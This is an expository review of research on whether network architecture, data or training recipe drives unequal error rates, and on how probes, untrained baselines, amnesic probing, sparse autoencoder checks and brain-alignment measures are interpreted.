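Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues made the strongest case for architecture as a source of unequal error rates in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2022, published 2023). They trained 29 architectures in 355 runs on gender-balanced subsets of CelebA and of VGGFace2, a larger collection. They trained each architecture 9 to 13 times, varying the head, learning rate and optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). Among models with less than 30% error, error and rank disparity were only weakly correlated (0.11 on CelebA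 and 0.29 on VGGFace2), so choosing the most accurate model does not reliably give the fairest one.

The researchers used Pareto dominance to compare models on two measures at once. One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For example, a model with 4% error and a disparity of 0.3 dominates one with 5% error and the same disparity. Neither of the two dominates a model with 3% error and a disparity of 0.5, or is dominated by it, because that model has lower error but higher disparity. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front.

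The Dual Path Network (DPN), a convolutional design, had the lowest error and was on the front for both datasets, so the researchers searched among variations of it. They replaced its repeating block with three operations, each chosen from nine kinds of convolution, which gives 9³ = 729 architectures. The search worked as follows:

1. Choose an architecture, head, optimiser and learning rate.
2. Train the network for 25 passes through the data, and continue up to 100 passes only if it looks promising.
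3. Measure its error and rank disparity on validation images and combine them into one score.
4. Use a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next combination.

The search produced three candidates for CelebA and one for VGGFace2, and the researchers retrained each with three seeds. They compared these networks with standard ones, with and without three existing methods for reducing bias. "Flipped" randomly changes some training labels of the group with higher accuracy, "Angular" uses a different margin of separation for each group, and SensitiveNets is designed to remove gender information from the network's output. Each cell below gives the error in percent, then the rank disparity. Names beginning with SMAC refer to networks from the search.

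| Trained on VGGFace2 | SMAC_301 | DPN | ReXNet | Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No method added | 3.66; 0.23 | 3.56; 0.27 | 4.09; 0.27 | 5.47; 0.38 |
| Flipped | 4.95; 0.18 | 5.87; 0.32 | 5.73; 0.45 | 5.75; 0.44 |
| Angular | 4.14; 0.25 | 6.06; 0.36 | 5.47; 0.26 | 5.23; 0.25 |
| SensitiveNets | 6.20; 0.41 | 4.76; 0.34 | 4.75; 0.25 | 5.03; 0.30 |

| Trained on CelebA | SMAC_680 | SMAC_000 | ArcFace |
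| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No method added | 3.22; 1.96 | 3.25; 2.18 | 11.30; 4.60 |
| Flipped | 12.42; 4.50 | 5.20; 0.03 | 13.56; 2.70 |
| Angular | 3.80; 4.16 | 3.45; 2.28 | 9.90; 5.60 |
| SensitiveNets | 3.29; 2.09 | 3.45; 2.18 | 9.10; 3.00 |

Without any of the existing methods, SMAC_301 and SMAC_680 dominate every standard network that uses one. The methods often made results worse. On DPN, for example, all three raised both the error and the disparity.

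Other comparisons are less secure. In the VGGFace2 table, the plain DPN's error of 3.56% is slightly lower than SMAC_301's, so SMAC_301 does not dominate it. Most of the study's appendix lists DPN's error as 3.98%, and with that figure SMAC_301 would dominate. The study also gives ArcFace's error on CelebA as 4.35% in one place and 11.30% in another, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The disparity of 0.03 for SMAC_000 with flipped labels may be partly luck, since flipping the labels more than doubled the disparity of SMAC_680.

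### Is the bias inherent to the architecture?

Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". All networks trained on a given dataset used the same gender-balanced faces, so the data cannot explain the differences between them. The training recipe might, however, because the search varied it along with the architecture.

Two of the networks the search found used learning rates of 0.28 and 0.32, about three times the standard 0.1 used for many of the baselines. The training recipe had a large effect on accuracy elsewhere in the study. On LFW, another face dataset, DPN scored 93.0% with one optimiser and 78.7% with another, while SMAC_301 scored 96.6%. Isolating the effect of architecture would require tuning the original DPN with the same search and comparing the results.

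Some of the spread also comes from seeds, which can affect fairness as well as accuracy. If each architecture has the same number of runs, then

observed variance between architectures = variance due to architecture + (variance between seeds / runs per architecture)

Suppose rank disparity has a standard deviation of 0.5 across single runs of many architectures and 0.4 across repeated runs of one architecture. The variance due to architecture is then 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, so its standard deviation is 0.3 rather than 0.5. The 355 runs each used a different combination of settings, so they do not provide the seed variance directly. Retraining the finalists three times gives only a rough estimate of it. Two standard designs, VoVNet and DenseNet, varied greatly between seeds.

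Dooley and colleagues also cite Cherepanova and colleagues' finding that networks with random weights identify men more accurately than women, even on a balanced test. These networks are untrained, so the gap cannot come from training data, but it could come from the test photographs. If pictures of the same man resemble each other more than pictures of the same woman do, because men change their hair and make-up less, almost any way of comparing pictures will identify men more accurately.

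A gap inherent to an architecture should persist when the training data changes. In the crossed experiment, every network was more accurate on men after training on equal numbers of men and women, and more accurate on women after training on women only. The search therefore supports the narrower claim that the choice of architecture and recipe can change the gap even when the training data is fixed.

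*Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the apparent role of architecture can depend on the other choices. It measures unfairness by adding up how far accuracy on light skin and accuracy on dark skin each differ from overall accuracy.

| Unfairness score | Ordinary data and training | Balanced data and fairness-aware training | Improvement |
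| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.233 | 0.153 | 0.080 |
| Architecture found by search | 0.176 | 0.151 | 0.024 |
| Improvement | 0.057 | 0.001 | |

The new architecture improves the score by 0.057 if it is introduced first and by almost nothing if it is introduced last. The two searched networks differ, so this is only roughly a crossed experiment. Sheng and colleagues also ran a search that gave fairness more weight, which reached 0.078 but lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Judging from the published accuracies, only about 1% of the test images show dark skin, so a few photographs can change the score considerably.

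### Worst-group accuracy in vision-language models

Researchers can also study design choices through matched comparisons of published models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that, like CLIP, match images with text. It again used CelebA, but to test recognition of blond hair rather than identification of people. Blond men are rare in the collection, so a model may use gender as a shortcut.

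They divided the images by hair colour and gender and reported

worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy in any group

If a model scores 94%, 92% and 90% on three groups and 45% on blond men, its worst-group accuracy is 45%, however few blond men there are. In the second test, UrbanCars, the model classifies a car as an urban or a rural type. Each picture combines a car with a background and another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Each of the three can be urban or rural, which gives eight groups. A low score can mean that the background or object misleads the model, but it can also mean that the model favours one answer whatever the background and object.

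To study a design choice, Sarridis and colleagues grouped models that matched on the other recorded factors, then subtracted the scores within each group. One such choice was the size of the square patches into which a model cuts an image. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but only 49 of 32 by 32. Patch size was studied in seven groups, and the models in each group shared the same model family, training data and image network size. The table shows the change in percentage points when patches grow from 16 to 32 pixels wide.

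| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-400M | −6.4 | +4.5 | −14.4 |
| WebLI-10B | −6.1 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | −4.2 | +7.0 | −1.6 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | −5.4 | +0.5 | −16.8 |
| OpenAI-400M | −4.9 | +3.6 | −21.6 |
| DataComp-1B | +4.5 | −3.4 | +9.2 |
| LAION-2B | −4.1 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Average | −3.8 | +1.6 | −6.8 |

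On average, larger patches lowered scores by 6.8 points on UrbanCars and raised them by 1.6 on CelebA. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the kind of image may matter, since a face fills a close-up while a car is only part of a scene. However, they see no clear effect on CelebA, and the UrbanCars result is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from the seven changes run from about −17 to +3 points on UrbanCars and from −2 to +5 on CelebA.

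Matching can only remove recorded differences. Two published models with the same labels may still differ in training length, learning rate, augmentation or seed. The DataComp pair probably differs in one of these ways or a similar one, because it is the only pair in which larger patches improved ImageNet accuracy. Image size also varied. For the models trained on WebLI-10B, the UrbanCars score listed for 16-pixel patches is the average of four models that take images of different sizes.

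The researchers also compared models of different sizes from the same family, with the same training data, patch size and image size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, larger models did 4.2 points worse on average, but they did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so a few large drops account for the average.

Sarridis and colleagues consider training data a more reliable influence. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. The researchers attribute the whole difference to curation, but these averages cover models of different designs. DFNDR-2B was introduced together with the MobileCLIP2 models, the highest-scoring family on UrbanCars, so some of the difference may come from the architecture or training recipe of those models.

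## Reading hidden layers: probes and untrained networks

Researchers also look for the effects of data and architecture in the activations of a network's hidden layers. In the texture experiments, probes could often recover an object's shape from networks that usually classified by texture. But a probe is a trained model too, so its accuracy doesn't depend only on what the network learned.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

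Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo turns each word into a vector based on its spelling, then passes the vectors through two recurrent layers that add information from the rest of the sentence. Testing whether a layer distinguishes parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, takes three steps:

1. Run about 40,000 sentences through ELMo with its weights frozen, and record the layer's vector for each word.
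2. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict each word's part of speech from its vector. The right answers come from human annotators, who used 45 categories.
3. Test the probe on sentences it has not trained on.

The simplest probe is linear:

s = Ah + b

Here h is the word's vector and s holds a score for each of the 45 categories. Training adjusts A and b so that the right category gets the highest score. On ELMo's first layer, this probe was 97.2% accurate.

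Some of that accuracy may come from ELMo learning to separate nouns from verbs during training. But the architecture also passes each word's identity from the input to the hidden layers, and even random weights would preserve much of that information. The probe can then learn from its own labelled data that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is usually a noun.

### Random labels as a control

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang designed a control task. They gave every word type, meaning every distinct word, a random label from the same 45 and kept that label wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might count as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They then trained the same kind of probe on both tasks and subtracted:

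selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on parts of speech and by 21.6 on random labels. Because the larger probe can memorise so much, its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced that accuracy and made the probe much more selective, meaning that the gap between its accuracy on parts of speech and on random labels widened. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way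 to restrain probes, did not reliably widen this gap.

A less selective probe is sometimes the better choice. A second task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. A probe with a hidden layer was about 3 points more accurate than a simpler one, though its selectivity was slightly below zero. ELMo may hold some grammatical information in a form that a simple probe cannot extract.

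*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, and researchers have adapted them to new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to a right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

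### Probing an untrained network

Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on a version of ELMo with random weights in its recurrent layers, to see how much of the information in a layer comes from training. A control task does not measure this. The table gives accuracy for the simplest probe on each task.

| | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity | Grammatical dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
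| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 |

On parts of speech, the second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points. Hewitt and Liang argue that training added more than this gap suggests, because the control scores show that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. A probe there has less opportunity to memorise words, so it must rely more on something ELMo learned. Their argument is plausible but indirect. An earlier experiment by Zhang and Bowman, which they describe, supports it more directly, because trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probe had fewer labelled sentences to learn from. ELMo's trained layers also clearly outperform the untrained network on grammatical dependence, where knowing the word itself helps less.

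The baseline also keeps the word vectors from the trained ELMo, so some of its 96.3% comes from training on text. Comparing it with the trained ELMo therefore shows only what the recurrent layers learned about context.

Control scores depend on the network as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it, but the same linear probe scores 75.7% on one set of activations and 65.2% on another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a new kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on random labels and so looked unselective, although other tests had suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that the control score reflects the probe alone.

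*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the two tasks require different skills. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations. Of two equally accurate probes, the one that needs more examples or a more complicated rule then scores worse.

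### From presence to use

A network may contain information that it never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the last layer and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common category. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

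Probes could find the start and end of phrases with 83% to 85% accuracy, but removing this information did not make BERT any worse at predicting words. Removing part-of-speech information made it much worse. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property hurt prediction (rank correlation 0.09), though six is a small sample.

The removal method caused some of the damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared the original method with two more precise ones. For each category, mean projection deletes the direction from the average vector of all other categories to the average vector of that category. LEACE is a related method that provably removes all linear information about the property. The table shows BERT's accuracy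 at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal. "Fine" labels divide words into 45 parts of speech, and "coarse" labels divide them into 12.

| | Fine categories removed | Random directions removed | Coarse categories removed | Random directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original method, 2020 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Original method, repeated | 14.6 | 4.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
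| Mean projection | 65.4 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 71.0 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In the repeated experiment, the original method had to delete 765 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors to remove the fine categories. Deleting 765 random directions did even more damage, so the result is not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Mean projection needed only 45 deletions, and deleting 45 random directions did almost no harm. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but the effect of removing the coarse categories was only 4 to 7 points in the repeated experiment, compared with 32 in 2020.

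As a further check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the network the correct categories back. Accuracy rose to about 97% with the two precise methods, so those methods had removed little useful information besides the categories.

In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting, so the task was close to copying. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing coarse part-of-speech information still lowered accuracy, from 57% to 33%. A removal that doesn't change behaviour is harder to interpret, because the information may survive in a non-linear form, or an earlier layer may already have used it, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries.

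### Interpretability tools on random weights

Researchers can also use untrained networks to check newer tools. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer. With some methods, the map barely changed when they replaced the trained weights with random ones, so it cannot explain what the network learned. The input and the architecture alone can produce a convincing pattern, as they do with the U-shaped gradients of untrained language models.

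Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and nearly all the weights z are zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, such as legal language.

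Because a dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, researchers score them automatically. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature. It then uses the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages are the ones that activate the feature.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave a word a new random vector each time it occurred, so consistent word vectors are apparently enough for a good score.

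Most features in the random networks, however, responded to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract concepts. As with ELMo's untrained layers, random weights preserve information about which word is present. Features that respond to a single word score well because an explanation such as "active on the word *file*" is easy to check.

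Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, defended sparse autoencoders by blaming the scoring method. They noted that Anthropic had trained one on a random network in 2023 and found mostly single-word features or ones that made little sense. One commenter was not surprised that the method finds features of the data rather than of the model. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores do not prove that sparse autoencoders learn anything from trained networks.

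Stricter measures do separate trained from random networks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high scores for a random GPT-2, but its features did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder with another seed. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for concepts in a network's own dimensions, without an autoencoder. Average detection scores (guessing gives 0.5) were 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random copies. None of the 175 concepts reached the study's threshold in the random copies of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in the random copy of Mistral. The study attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input words that survive random weights.

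The autoencoder needs its own control, as a probe does. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. These partly randomised autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

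The comparison on real models is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because the baseline that came closest to full training on reconstruction and interpretability was far from purely random. Its directions could still move, as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a learned feature at right angles to its start.

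### Comparing networks with brains and people

Vision researchers face a similar problem when they measure how closely a network resembles the brain. One common measure, linear predictivity, works like a probe. Researchers show the same images to a network and an animal, train a regression to predict the neural recordings from the network's activations, and test it on new images. Another measure, representational similarity analysis, checks whether pairs of images that produce similar activations in the network also produce similar responses in the brain, and it involves no such training.

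These measures can disagree about the same network. Suppose a brain area responds strongly to animals and weakly to tools, and two networks each have 100 yes/no features. In network A, one feature marks animals, and in network B, 50 features do. The rest are random. A regression can predict the brain area perfectly from either network, because it can put all its weight on the features that mark animals. Without fitting, all features count equally:

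| Average number of matching features | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two animals | 50.5 | 75 |
| An animal and a tool | 49.5 | 25 |

Linear predictivity would rate the two networks equally, because it uses a fitted mapping and measures whether the information is present. Similarity analysis involves no fitting and measures whether that information dominates the activations, so it would strongly favour B.

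In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks, varying the architecture and the amount of data. They used linear predictivity to compare the networks with recordings from four visual areas of the primate brain. To compare behaviour, they trained a classifier on each network's activations and checked whether it confused the same objects as primates do.

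Before training, some networks already scored above zero on matching neural recordings, but all scored close to zero on matching behaviour. Convolutional networks such as ResNet started with higher neural scores than vision transformers and ConvNeXt. The images and regression were the same for every network, so this difference comes from the architecture. It mostly disappeared with enough training data, so the effect of architecture depended on the amount of data. With more training, neural scores levelled off at about 0.48 out of 1, while behavioural scores kept rising.

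Architecture seems to matter much less for how well networks match human judgements of similarity. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used 1.46 million answers from people who saw three images and picked the odd one out. A network's odd one out is the image left after pairing the two with the most similar activations. Guessing matches people's answers 33.3% of the time, and no network can score above about 67% because people often disagree with each other.

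Scores differed clearly between ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives but were similar across architectures trained with the same objective, even though the ImageNet accuracies of those architectures varied widely. Models trained on larger, more varied datasets or on images with text did better. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that data and objective matter far more than architecture. They compared trained networks, so their conclusion is compatible with the architectural differences Gokce and Schrimpf found before training. It also concerns similarities taken directly from the activations. After the researchers fitted a linear transformation to human answers, agreement with people rose substantially, even on new images, so the networks held relevant information that their raw similarities did not reflect.

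In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on the same ImageNet photographs with the same architecture and recipe, varying only the number of categories in the objective. A small convolutional network trained on eight broad categories derived from CLIP matched human similarity judgements better than the same design trained on the usual 1,000, and better than every large pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP. Training on eight categories built from hand-picked distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) also produced a closer match than training on the 1,000.

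The human data covers 1,854 kinds of object, which divide mainly into broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles. The measure therefore favours a network that separates these groups strongly, whether or not it can tell similar objects apart.

The effect of training also depends on the brain area. In Mehta and Bonner's similarity analysis, an untrained network best matched macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In higher areas, networks trained on a few meaningful categories did much better than untrained ones, but networks trained on categories based on raw pixel values did worse.

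### Can the scores tell models apart?

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. A model counted as tied with the best if its average score fell within the 95% confidence interval of the best score. In most brain regions several models tied, including ones that differed in architecture, training data and objective.

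When measured by linear predictivity, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. A measure that has reached this ceiling can hide real effects of architecture and data, as scores near 100% did on CIFAR-10. Similarity analysis showed no such ceiling. The number of ties also depends on the statistical test. All models were compared with the same ten people, so comparing two models person by person would probably have revealed smaller differences.

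To separate the tied models, Höfling and colleagues added a requirement based on how similar each visual region is to the others, a pattern that is stable from person to person. A model of V1 should match V1 and also reproduce its pattern of similarities to other regions. No model reproduced these patterns as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest overall scores on both standard measures, failed the requirement for most regions.
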